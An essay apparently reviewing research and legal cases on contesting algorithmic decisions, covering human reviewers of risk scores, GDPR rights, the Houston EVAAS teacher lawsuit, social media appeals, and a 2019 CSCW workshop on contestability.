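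Some professionals hardly defer to software at all. In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk assessment before deciding whether to release defendants until trial. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 percent of them. Green and Chen (2019) report in *Disparate Interactions* that the judges' actual rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then fell back towards its earlier level.

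Taken together, the evidence supports the premise that people sometimes follow a machine too readily and sometimes ignore it, which is weaker than the claim that reviewers defer to machines. Human review works as a safeguard only if reviewers follow the machine when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. Green and Chen tested whether people do this.

### Can reviewers tell when the machine is wrong?

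Ben Green and Yiling Chen, of Harvard University, recruited 554 people in 2018 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read short profiles of 25 real defendants whom US courts had released before trial, and estimated each defendant's chance of being rearrested or failing to appear in court. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score from a model Green and Chen had built to resemble those in use.

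Because the defendants' cases were over, the researchers could mark every estimate. Let *p* be the estimated risk, and let *o* be 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 if not. The estimate then earns

1 − (*p* − *o*)².

Someone earned 0.96 for giving a 20 percent risk to a defendant who stayed out of trouble, and 0.36 for giving the same defendant 80 percent. In the results below, the false positive rate is how often predictions wrongly marked a defendant as likely to violate.

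| | People alone | People with the score | The model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score clearly helped. It moved people's average mark

(0.786 − 0.756) / (0.807 − 0.756) ≈ 59 percent

of the way from their unaided level to the model's. But they would have done better still by copying it. Only 23.7 percent of those who saw the score beat the model, while 64.1 percent did worse.

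Participants were also poor at judging their own performance and the model's. Those who were more confident tended to have done worse, and their ratings of the model's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the 25 defendants they saw. These results give reason to doubt that people can tell when to rely on a risk score. Defenders of the scores often say that judges can, and that judges have the final word. The participants were laypeople, though, and judges might do better.

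People also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When it was higher than the unaided group's estimate, it had a 25.9 percent stronger influence on predictions about Black defendants than on predictions about white ones. Suppose people would estimate a defendant's risk at 30 percent without the score, and the score is 50 percent. At the average levels of influence Green and Chen measured, people who saw the score would predict about 44 percent for a Black defendant and 41 percent for a white one. The model had no information about race. Some of the bias came from people counting a long criminal record twice, since the score already reflected it.

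That double counting bears on the premise about what a reviewer can see. Participants read the same five facts the model used (age, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates), plus only race and gender. They had almost nothing legitimate to add, so any disagreement with the model amounted to weighing the same facts differently, which models tend to do better.

For this reason, Almada thought that a person at the end of an automated process might not be a real safeguard. The reviewer needs the authority to change the result and must be able to base the decision on more than the system's output. The second officer at the first bank in our example has the authority, but she has only the model's estimate to go on until the applicant tells her about the cleared debt.

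In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends judging whether a person's involvement counts by examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An officer with full authority but only three minutes for each file would presumably lack capacity.

### Blame without control

A reviewer who adds little protection may still be useful to an organisation as someone to hold responsible. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studied automation at the research institute Data & Society, called this a moral crumple zone. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, it protects the technology at the person's expense. She used the idea to challenge the promise of a "human in the loop", which, according to the talk abstract in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on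 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, assures people that human judgement can always override automation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they acted on false information from a display that someone else had designed, in a plant whose managers had left a recurring fault unrepaired.

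Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the crew. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring aircraft more than flying them. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. Elish points out that under the certification rules an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, which meant that only the crew could have failed by that standard.

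Her most recent case came from Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road in March 2018. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the company had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver, who had been looking down before the collision, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

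Elish chose well-known accidents, so her cases can't show how common the pattern is, and she studied public blame more than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample in which the press blamed the computer, after a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the story became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of work.

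The misplaced blame in these cases doesn't by itself justify contestable design, since one could respond by making manufacturers liable without changing any interface. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli preferred to give professionals more control, to match the responsibility they already carry. But more control reduces the unfairness only if professionals can realistically use it. If a hospital's software has a prominent button for disputing a recommendation, a doctor who didn't press it becomes easier to blame, even if she had no time to investigate.

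### A right to a reviewer and a right to contest

Almada started with the person affected by the decision, rather than the reviewer, and with her rights under the GDPR. The regulation generally protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, but it allows exceptions, including when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, Article 22(3) requires at least three safeguards. Yurrita Semperena's (2025) doctoral thesis from Delft, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, quotes them as rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision.

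In a paper presented at a conference on AI and law in June 2019, Almada identified two kinds of problem with the right to human intervention. One was that its scope was unclear. It might cover only decisions with no human involvement, or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. Under the narrow reading, a bank could avoid the rule by having an officer click to confirm each refusal, though the SCHUFA judgment later made this harder.

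The other problems were practical. An applicant may not know enough to use her right, or the person who intervenes may be biased and leave her worse off. Almada's answer was "contestability by design". Lyons and colleagues quote the paper as requiring, at minimum, a system built so that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention in a particular decision. In our example, the bank would have to tell the applicant that a model had assessed her, keep a record of what the model used, and give her a way to bring in a person who could change the result.

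Almada wanted designers to treat contestability as a requirement at every stage of a system's life, including before it has made any decisions. People whom a system will affect could dispute early on how it represents them, using methods from participatory design. If a bank plans to treat a gap in employment as a sign of risk, carers and recent parents could object before the bank refuses anyone on that basis. An appeal, by contrast, can come only after the harm and usually concerns one person's result.

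Almada also cited the 2017 psychotherapy paper, in which Hirsch and colleagues had a design principle with no legal right behind it. This connected their work to the separate discussion of the GDPR, which granted a right but didn't specify how to design for it. Combining the two doesn't settle how much a bank must build. Almada's minimum still relies on a human reviewer, so any weakness in the reviewer's judgement remains, but it lets the applicant start the review and inform it.

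The Italian legal scholar Claudio Sarra argued in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020) that the right to contest cannot be reduced to the right to human intervention or to a general objection to the result. On this view, contesting means making arguments and getting an answer to them. For example, an applicant refused because of a debt may claim that the debt is gone. An officer who reviews the file and confirms the refusal without replying has intervened but has not answered that claim.

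Yurrita Semperena points out that, on Sarra's reading, an applicant who asks for human intervention could lose her stronger right to contest the decision. Article 22(3) applies to fully automated decisions, and a decision arguably stops being fully automated once a person with the power to change the result has stepped in. Yurrita Semperena also notes that nothing in the article obliges the reviewer to act in the applicant's interest, so a bank officer might change the result to suit the bank.

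More recent legal writing treats genuine human oversight and the right to challenge a decision as separate protections. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, which considers the law after the SCHUFA judgment, lists both as safeguards alongside explainable AI, which it describes as legally necessary but insufficient.

People affected by decisions also seem to distinguish human oversight from a way to appeal. In an online experiment for her thesis, Yurrita Semperena varied whether a decision process included explanations, human oversight and a way to appeal. Explanations and appeals made people see the process as fairer, but she found no evidence that oversight did. In a further study, human intervention did have a positive effect, and she concluded that it should mean more than a person making the final decision. The two results leave open how much a human in the loop reassures people. They also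 concern how fair a process seems, and a process can seem fair while producing bad decisions.

### One case at a time

Suppose a data supplier's late reports cause the bank to refuse 200 creditworthy people in a year. Ten of them complain, and a careful officer reverses all ten refusals. She has a perfect record on the cases she reviewed. The other 190 still have no loan, and next year the bank will refuse a similar number.

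In the kind of system Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli wanted, the ten complaints would lead someone to the supplier. But complaints don't reveal all of a system's faults, as the therapists' unchallenged high scores showed. Lyons and colleagues made this point with an analogy to Australian administrative law, under which individuals can seek review of a government decision and an ombudsman can investigate widespread problems that no single case would reveal. They suggested that audits, in which third parties measure an algorithm against goals set in advance, might be better than individual challenges at finding discrimination.

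The limits of a single override therefore support auditing at least as much as contestability. They also don't justify feeding every correction back into the model. In Green and Chen's experiment, people predicted a higher risk than the risk score did in 30 percent of their predictions about Black defendants and 22 percent of those about white defendants. A model that learned from corrections like these would spread its reviewers' bias to cases they had never seen, whereas a bad case-by-case override affects only one person.

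### Would a challenge depend on the same fallible people?

An obvious objection to this argument is that if people can't judge a model's output when an employer asks them to review it, a better interface won't enable them to. Someone also has to rule on each challenge, and that person may defer to the model as readily as any other reviewer.

One reply is that design affects what fallible people do. Green and Chen tested this in a larger experiment in 2019, in which 1,156 people predicted defendants' behaviour and 732 predicted whether borrowers would repay real Lending Club loans. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* compares six arrangements. One group worked without a score, a second saw the score, and a third found the model's answer already filled in. A fourth made their own predictions before seeing the score and then revised them. A fifth saw which factors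 had pushed the score up or down, and a sixth learned the true outcome after each prediction.

People who were shown a score predicted reliably better than people working alone, except in the arrangement that also told them the outcomes. Predictions for both defendants and loans were most accurate when people made their own first and revised it after seeing the score. This order makes people study the case before the score can influence them, and an employer could adopt it cheaply.

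Under every arrangement, however, people remained unable to evaluate their own accuracy or the model's, and they didn't rely on the model more when it performed better. Racial bias persisted in every version of the defendant task (the loan records didn't include race). Showing people the reasons for a score didn't fix any of these problems, which is consistent with the observation in *Shaping Our Tools* that research on whether explanations improve decisions was inconclusive.

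Later researchers had some success by changing when people receive advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) used a similar task but had software learn when to show its prediction. On accuracy and racial fairness considered together, this selective advice did better than letting people predict first and then always showing them the software's prediction. The gaps between error rates for Black and white defendants were also significantly smaller than the model's own, even though race was available to the people but not to the model. Human involvement can therefore make a process fairer under the right conditions.

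These experiments support the claim that design matters. They offer less support for contestability in particular, because no participant could correct a false entry, question the model about a case or hear from the defendant. The most successful designs showed people the model's advice later or less often, but gave them no more power to challenge the model.

A better reply to the objection is that a challenge can give the reviewer an easier task. Most loan officers can reliably check whether a receipt shows that an applicant paid off a debt, but it is very hard to estimate whether a stranger's chance of default is 7 percent or 16 percent. The applicant has supplied the fact that Green and Chen's participants lacked. This works when records are false or information is missing. It doesn't help when the dispute is about how heavily a model should weigh a true fact, because the reviewer must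 again choose between her own judgement and the model's prediction.

### When overriding a good model makes things worse

Even well-informed people can do harm by overruling an accurate model. Consider a simple yes-or-no decision in which reversing a wrong answer makes it right. Let *e* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that a reviewer reverses, and *a* the share of correct answers that she reverses by mistake. She improves the results only if

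*eh* > (1 − *e*)*a*.

Suppose a model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and a human reviewer corrects half of its errors. She adds five correct answers, but she loses that gain if she also reverses five of the 90 that were right. If the model is wrong in only two cases and she again corrects half, one mistaken reversal among the other 98 cancels her gain. As models improve, reviewers have to be much more selective about which answers they reverse to be of any use.

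An organisation has to measure its reviewers' performance to find out whether their oversight works. Almada recommended comparing the performance of human-controlled and fully automated procedures. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that without such assessment, oversight may fail to protect people or even leave them worse off.

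Child protection offers some of the best evidence from real workplaces. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool shows call workers a risk score when someone reports a concern about a child, and the workers decide whether to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) used a technical glitch that had caused the tool to display some wrong scores, though often only slightly wrong. The workers changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike Green and Chen's participants, they were professionals who had information besides the score, because they had heard the caller's concerns themselves.

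*Better Together?* (2025) describes a more recent field experiment, also with child-protection staff. Workers could see an algorithm's score for children in one group but not for those in the other. The algorithm predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, and the researchers compared how much harm the children in each group later suffered. Access to the tool reduced racial disparities in harm among children whose predicted risk was low. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the tool neither significantly widened nor narrowed the disparities that researchers examined, and in Green and Chen's online experiments people used scores in racially biased ways. The effects of combining people and algorithms evidently vary with the setting, so a result from one workplace is weak evidence about another.

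The 2025 experiment compared workers who had the score with workers who didn't, so it shows what the score adds to human judgement. Testing whether workers improve on the score would require a third group of cases decided by the score alone, which would be hard to justify when children's safety is at stake.

The danger of bad overrides also depends on which cases reach the reviewer, so contestation may have an advantage over routine review. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and its reviewers reverse half of the wrong refusals they see and 10 percent of the right ones. If they review all 1,000, they correct 50 mistakes but create 90 new ones. If they review only the refusals that applicants contest, and 60 of the wrongly refused applicants and 90 of the others do so, they correct 30 mistakes and create 9 with no improvement in their judgement.

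That benefit depends entirely on the assumption that wrongly refused people are more likely to complain. If both groups complained at the same rate, the reviewers would again do more harm than good. The rates will differ only if applicants can see enough of their own records to recognise a mistake. Even then, 40 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants in this example never contest the decision, so no reviewer looks at their cases.

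## How did the people being judged enter the discussion?

Better software for loan officers might never help those 40 applicants, because the applicants don't use it. Hirsch's team and the Berkeley researchers began with professionals who could see the screen. Other work in the same years began with the person a decision is about and what she would need to get it changed. This work drew mainly on courts, lawsuits and complaints procedures.

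### An appeal needs somewhere to go

Kristen Vaccaro and Karrie Karahalios wrote "Algorithmic Appeals" for a 2017 workshop on trustworthy algorithmic decision-making, which the US National Science Foundation held with Michigan State University. A participant's post on Joho the Blog, *Workshop*, describes a two-day meeting of computer scientists and people from law, policy, library science and philosophy. Participants contributed two-page white papers, a format better suited to outlining a problem than to testing a design.

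Vaccaro and Karahalios looked at three settings where people already ask for decisions to be reviewed: the courts, credit scoring and insurance claims. Lyons and colleagues report that the pair wanted to learn how these systems let people contest decisions and what difficulties an appeal against an algorithm would face. Vaccaro and Karahalios concluded that people need to be able to interpret a decision to contest it, but also need a system that supports appeals.

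The loan applicant with her receipt also needs such a system, and it matters who decides her appeal. A judge should have no stake in the result, whereas an insurer that reviews its own refusal saves money by confirming it. Anyone designing an appeal against an algorithm has to choose one of these arrangements or something in between, and explaining the algorithm more clearly won't settle that choice.

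### The Houston teachers

Under Texas law, a Houston schoolteacher facing dismissal could already bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses and present her own evidence at a formal hearing before a hearing examiner. But from the 2011–12 school year, the case against her could rest on a score that neither she nor the school district could reproduce.

The score came from EVAAS, which the district licensed from the software company SAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains how it worked. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. In slightly simplified notation, let *g* be the estimated difference and *s* its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The teacher's rating depended on

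*g* / *s*.

A score of 2 or more put a teacher in the highest of five bands, and a score below −2 put her in the lowest. If the standard error was 2 and her students' growth fell 4.02 points short of the average, she scored −2.01 and was in the lowest band. If it fell 3.98 points short, she scored −1.99 and was one band higher. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between those two scores.

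The district attached serious consequences to these ratings. From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It also evaluated principals on progress towards that goal. The district "exited" 20.3 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective in the 2011–12 school year, and 25 percent two years later.

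SAS withheld its trade secrets even from the district, which did not audit the scores or hire anyone to do so. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of their students, with the share of each student's instruction they were responsible for. The district conceded that no teacher could reproduce her score from this. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had.

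Finding an error would not have been enough either, because the district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one score alone. It would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. When the loan applicant produces her receipt, the bank can correct her file without changing anyone else's, but correcting one Houston teacher's score might have lowered a colleague's rating. To verify her own score, a teacher would also have needed the data behind everyone else's.

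### What the court decided

The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers dismissed for drug use. The laboratory results were the only meaningful evidence against them, but the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them tested independently. An appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith reasoned that teachers likewise needed a chance to test the accuracy of their scores. The district replied that a hearing officer could give the score as much or as little weight as he liked. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

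The district had asked Smith to decide the whole case in its favour without a trial. He refused on one claim, that its procedures gave teachers no meaningful way to challenge their scores, which left that claim undecided. He ruled for the district on the other three. The teachers had argued that EVAAS was an irrational way to judge them, but the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts agreed that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith also rejected claims that the system was too vague and that it violated equal protection.

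Smith did not find that any individual score was wrong, and he did not order SAS to disclose anything. He wrote that when a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The AFT, the national teachers' union, nevertheless said in a statement that Smith had "rejected" the algorithm.

Lyons and colleagues also slightly overstate the result when they write that twelve teachers successfully argued their case. The opinion lists nine teachers and the Houston union as plaintiffs. Twelve was the number of members the union's president identified as having lost continuing contracts over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts without termination proceedings, so anyone judging the system by its hearing outcomes would have missed them.

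The parties settled before trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge those scores. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to advise on appraisals. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (October 2017) describes the district as having agreed to stop using EVAAS, but by the union's account, the district could in principle still dismiss teachers over value-added scores they were able to check. The Houston union's president said that none of the district's contractors was willing or able to provide such a score.

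Smith had separated the complaint that SAS might have miscalculated a score by its own method from the complaint that growth in test results is a poor measure of teaching. The teachers made progress only on the first. Even if they had been able to contest every calculation, they would still have been judged by a standard that many of them thought was wrong.

### Appeals that nobody answered

Most of the social media platforms that Sarah Myers West studied let users appeal when moderators removed their posts. Her 2018 survey covered 519 users. According to Lyons and colleagues, 230 of them had appealed and 245 had chosen not to.

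Some of those who appealed said the platform had told them they could appeal but not how. Others were frustrated because they got no reply or resolution, or could not get a human involved. Some of those who didn't appeal had not known how, and some had not expected an answer. The experience of those who did appeal suggests that expecting no answer was often reasonable.

People who answer a survey about moderation may have had worse experiences than most users, so the proportions could differ elsewhere. But the reasons they gave matter for the earlier example of the bank with 1,000 refusals, where reviewing only contested cases worked well because wrongly refused applicants complained more often. If applicants don't know how to complain, or assume nobody will reply, the bank loses that advantage and might mistake their silence for agreement.

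Earlier complaints to the project Online Censorship describe some of the same problems. CBLDF's *First Online Censorship Report Confirms Pitfalls of Social Media Moderation* (2016) describes 16 people whom Facebook had suspended for using a false identity. Ten appealed, and four of those never got a response. Three others said they would have appealed if they had known how. One user submitted three separate forms of identification and still didn't get her account back.

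*What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor, Myers West and colleagues, 2019) used 380 survey responses from people subject to moderation to make demands for transparency more specific. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) examined the automated appeals open to people such as activists and sex educators who had lost posts or accounts, and found loopholes that left room for discrimination.

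### Flags and arguments

In June 2018, Mulligan and Kluttz, who were also studying lawyers' software, helped run a workshop at Berkeley on what to do about opaque and unfair algorithms. Google funded the workshop, and two Google employees helped organise it. One panel discussed the autonomy of people subject to automated decisions. *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop* (Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz, 2018) develops the panel's discussion into an argument about how platforms collect complaints.

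The most common method is the "flag" button, which lets a user report a post and usually choose a reason from a short list. Flagging takes seconds, and the company can sort millions of reports because they all have the same form. But a user whose complaint isn't on the list can't express it. The company may later tell her whether the post broke the rules, but often not why, and she has no say in the rules. Burrell and colleagues conclude that flagging mostly puts users to work enforcing the company's policies.

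Wikipedia gives the public much more influence than most companies do. Its volunteer editors debate policies in public, and anyone may join. Automated programs called bots carry out more than 3,000 tasks on the site, and anyone can message a bot's owner. An owner who doesn't respond can lose his account, and his bot can be disabled.

The drawback of open debate is that it takes a lot of effort. Editors often spend many hours a week on the site, and newcomers have to learn specialised tools and unwritten customs before they can argue effectively. Someone who has just lost her income is unlikely to have the time. Open debate can therefore favour people with the most leisure and confidence, while a flag button is available to everybody but achieves little. Burrell and colleagues thought the options between these two were a promising subject for research.

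Burrell and colleagues also asked who has to complain. If a system misjudges members of a minority more often, they suffer more errors and also have to report more of them. The researchers suggest relying more on allies and organised groups. The Houston lawsuit supports this suggestion, since few teachers could have paid for more than three years of litigation without a union.

Some people complain successfully by avoiding the official channel. When Google's image software put a racist label on a photograph of two African-Americans, the engineer who had posted the picture wrote about it on Twitter, and the story spread widely. He probably got more attention than he would have by flagging the label, but most people don't have a large following or a talent for publicity.

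### People who never touch the system

Partway through their discussion, Burrell and colleagues criticise their own vocabulary. They had used the word "user" about 40 times, although many of the people they were concerned about never use the software. For example, a court official operates a risk-assessment tool, and the defendant only receives the score. Even if the tool has a button for reporting mistakes, the defendant has to persuade the official to press it.

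Participants at the same workshop heard about research by the sociologist Angèle Christin that shows the imbalance clearly. Some probation officers changed the criteria they entered until the tool produced the score they thought a defendant deserved. This was an improvised way of contesting the tool's output, and the officers may often have been right. But the defendant benefited only if the officer was sympathetic, and could do nothing if the officer raised the score.

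Burrell and colleagues recommended that organisations let people appeal and request human review wherever possible, especially where people cannot opt out. Someone who dislikes Google's search results can try another search engine, but Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had no such alternative when a new algorithm sharply reduced her health benefits through an opaque process with no built-in appeal. Indiana's automated welfare system also gave claimants no way to trigger a human review, according to research by Virginia Eubanks cited in the workshop report.

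### Notice, standing, a hearing and a remedy

Administrative lawyers had long dealt with people who must live with decisions they could not see being made. In their paper for the 2019 CSCW workshop, Lyons and colleagues listed the features of Australian administrative law that help or hinder people contesting government decisions, and turned each feature into questions for designers. They compiled the list informally, from Lyons's legal training and experience in government agencies.

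Good practice in Australia is to give notice before an unfavourable decision as well as after it. A bank that did this would write to tell the loan applicant that her file shows an unpaid debt and that it is about to refuse her. She would send the receipt and might never need to appeal. After a decision, the decision-maker should tell people how to seek a review, and those entitled to a review can ask for a statement of the facts found, the evidence and the reasons. Houston's dismissal letters gave low scores as the reason, but SAS kept the evidence behind those scores.

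People can complain only if they have standing. The Houston teachers could rely on the constitution because their employer was a public body and their contracts gave them a protected interest in their jobs. Someone the district declined to hire because of a low score would have had a much weaker claim, and a social media user may have only the rights the company chooses to grant. Lyons and colleagues asked whether everyone should be able to contest every algorithmic decision, or only those that affect certain rights or interests. This is harder to answer for a system like EVAAS, where one teacher's successful appeal could change a colleague's rating, so arguably the colleague should have a say too.

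A hearing can also vary in scope. In Australia, a merits reviewer considers whether an official reached the right decision on the facts, the law and the policy, while a court considers only whether the process was lawful. For algorithms, Lyons and colleagues wanted designers to specify whether people could dispute just the output or also the inputs, training data and decision rules. They also asked who would conduct the review, since running the same algorithm again might produce the same answer.

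The remedy depends on the reviewer. An Australian merits reviewer can make a new decision, but a court can only tell the original decision-maker to decide again. If an algorithm relied on a false input, someone must be able to produce a new result without it. The Houston school district said it could not do this for one teacher at a time.

Appeals cost money. A full hearing over every deleted post would be excessive, but an online form is inadequate when someone has lost a career. Lyons and colleagues expected the right process to vary with the stakes. The designers who judge how much process each kind of decision deserves will often work for the organisation that has to pay for it.

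## What did the 2019 CSCW workshop bring together, and what did it leave unsettled?

Lyons and colleagues wrote their paper for a workshop held on 9 November 2019 at the Hilton Hotel in Austin, Texas, as that year's CSCW conference opened. The five organisers came from three lines of work. Tad Hirsch had helped design the tool that graded therapists, Deirdre Mulligan and Daniel Kluttz had argued that lawyers and doctors should be able to challenge their software, and Kristen Vaccaro and Karrie Karahalios had written about appeals against algorithms.

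The organisers' five-page text, *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems*, is a plan for the workshop. According to the call for workshops from CSCW (2019), proposals were due on 5 July, four months before the workshop. The text therefore describes what the organisers hoped the day would achieve and does not include the participants' conclusions.

### What the organisers promised

Vaccaro and colleagues argued that designing for contestability could reveal a system's values, fit its design and use to its context, and build its legitimacy.

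The bank's threshold of 0.90 shows what they meant by values, since it reflects a judgement about how many creditworthy people the bank will turn away to avoid a bad loan. If an applicant can dispute the threshold, the bank has to defend that judgement. The lawyer supplied context when she taught her software that "gardening" meant price-fixing at one company.

Legitimacy is harder to assess because it depends on what the people being judged think of the system. An appeals process might persuade them that a bad system is fair. But an applicant who learns through an appeal that the bank set its threshold by looking only at its own losses may trust the bank less. In that case, the organisers' first benefit would undermine their third. A bank that wanted only legitimacy would then have a reason to offer appeals without disclosing how it set the threshold.

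The organisers also named some obstacles. Many systems are opaque, some deliberately, and designers have to show how these systems produce decisions in a way that is meaningful to users. Companies also want to protect their intellectual property, as SAS did in Houston. The CSCW conference listing gives the example of software that predicts reoffending, whose predictions defendants cannot appeal in court. In that case, the need to explain a decision conflicts with trade secrets and human rights.

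The remaining obstacle was gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. A therapist could do this by overusing "it sounds like". Gaming is a problem for contestable design because honest and dishonest people want the same information. A therapist could use a list of the phrases that lowered a score to find a transcription error or to learn what to avoid saying.

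### The missing taxonomy

The organisers hoped to develop a taxonomy of contestable systems but don't appear to have published one. The conference listing described a looser goal of producing a set of questions and some principles for answering them. It also included a plan to borrow from fields that already handle disputes, such as health, law and insurance.

A taxonomy would have been useful, because the systems that interested the organisers differ in ways that matter for design. CORE-MI's therapists both used the software and received its scores. Lawyers used document-review software to assess emails. Houston's teachers received scores from software they never used. A taxonomy based on who operates the system would group the therapists with the lawyers, but one based on who stands to lose would group them with the teachers. The organisers would have had to decide which grouping mattered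 more, or explain why both did.

### Earlier workshops on algorithms

CSCW researchers had been asking related questions for some years. In *Algorithms at Work*, Wagenknecht, Lee and colleagues (2016) invited studies of how people cope with software that organises their jobs. One of their examples was Uber, whose algorithm assigns passengers to drivers without considering the drivers' preferences. They wanted to know when drivers trust such a system and what workarounds drivers invent. They also pointed out that portraying algorithms as objective discourages people from questioning them, which fits what Hirsch's team later found among novice counsellors.

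The 2016 organisers asked how to make sure that workers, customers and employers have somewhere to turn when an algorithm is unfair, but this was one item in a long list that also covered physical infrastructure, labour markets and what the word "algorithm" means.

Min Kyung Lee, who helped run that event, also co-organised a 2018 workshop in Jersey City. *The Changing Contours of "Participation" in Data-driven, Algorithmic Ecosystems* (Lee, Brubaker and colleagues, 2018) is about who gets a say while a system is being built. In keeping with participatory design, the organisers held that people need enough influence to change a system's direction. They warned that people may not know an algorithm is there, that those consulted may not be those affected, and that a community may disagree about whether to automate at all. They planned to spend the day listing challenges, thinking up responses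 and ranking them, then turn the results into a "tactical toolkit".

The 2019 workshop took up problems that remain even after people have taken part in a system's design. A driver who helped write the rule for assigning passengers will still want an answer when it sends her forty miles for a short fare. The organisers limited the topic to disputes but took a broad view of who might raise them, with lay users, experts, regulators "and others" mentioned in the listing.

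### Fact-checkers and a feature Google withdrew

Emma Lurie, a Berkeley researcher who later studied lawyers with Mulligan, tried out the 2017 psychotherapy paper's strategies on another profession, fact-checking. Lurie's paper, *Considering Contestability in Automated Fact-Checking Systems*, looked at software for organisations that investigate public claims and publish verdicts on them. Lurie lists it as a contribution to the CSCW workshop.

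Fact-checking seemed a promising case. Under the profession's international code of principles, fact-checkers commit to being open about their sources, funding and methods, and to correcting errors honestly. Lurie compared the code with the 2017 strategies and found considerable overlap. Fact-checkers who relied on software that nobody could question would be violating their own principles.

Some of this software suggests which new statements deserve a check. Even the most promising systems had a precision of 0.23, meaning that more than three in four of the statements they suggested did not deserve one, and in an early trial a similar tool overwhelmed fact-checkers with unhelpful suggestions. Lurie proposed showing which features of a statement had prompted each suggestion, making suggestions easy to reject, and adding sliders so that someone who covers the environment, for example, could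 give more weight to what matters in that area. But Lurie also cites a 2018 experiment in which people could use sliders to alter a fact-checking system's results and still trusted its original predictions too much.

Other software matches old fact-checks to new articles that repeat the same claim. Google used it in Reviewed Claims, a feature that ran from November 2017 to January 2018. When someone searched for certain news publishers, a panel beside the results listed fact-checks of claims that Google attributed to them. Conservative publishers complained that Google was targeting them. Google removed a few matches and then the whole feature, saying it could not deliver the quality it wanted.

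For an undergraduate thesis, Lurie (2019), in *The Challenges of Algorithmically Assigning Fact-checks*, had already examined the feature, and the workshop paper drew on an analysis of twelve articles in which affected publishers complained about it. They made five kinds of objection:

- The fact-checker had not rated the claim false.
- The article was satire.
- The fact-check dealt with a different claim.
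- It dealt with a minor detail.
- The article only reported facts and made no broader political claim.

Lurie thought a robust appeals process could probably have settled all of these except the last, which raises the question of what fact-checks are for.

That now looks optimistic. *‘Highly Partisan’ and ‘Blatantly Wrong’*, a fuller study that Lurie and Mustafaraj published in 2020, describes a complaint by the Daily Caller, a conservative news site. The site had reported that Robert Mueller, who was investigating links between Russia and Donald Trump's campaign, had hired a Hillary Clinton donor. Google matched the article to a Washington Post fact-check of the claim that Mueller's team were all Clinton supporters. The article hadn't made that claim, so the match looks like a plain mistake.

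But the article also listed other members of the team who had given money to Democrats, and quoted a politician who doubted the investigation's independence. The Post's fact-check explained why such donations are not evidence of bias. Whoever heard the appeal would have to decide whether a fact-check must address an article's exact words or may address what the article implies. An appeals process can correct departures from a standard, but nobody had agreed on one here, and Google had not told publishers how it chose its matches. The phrase "a minor detail" raises the same problem.

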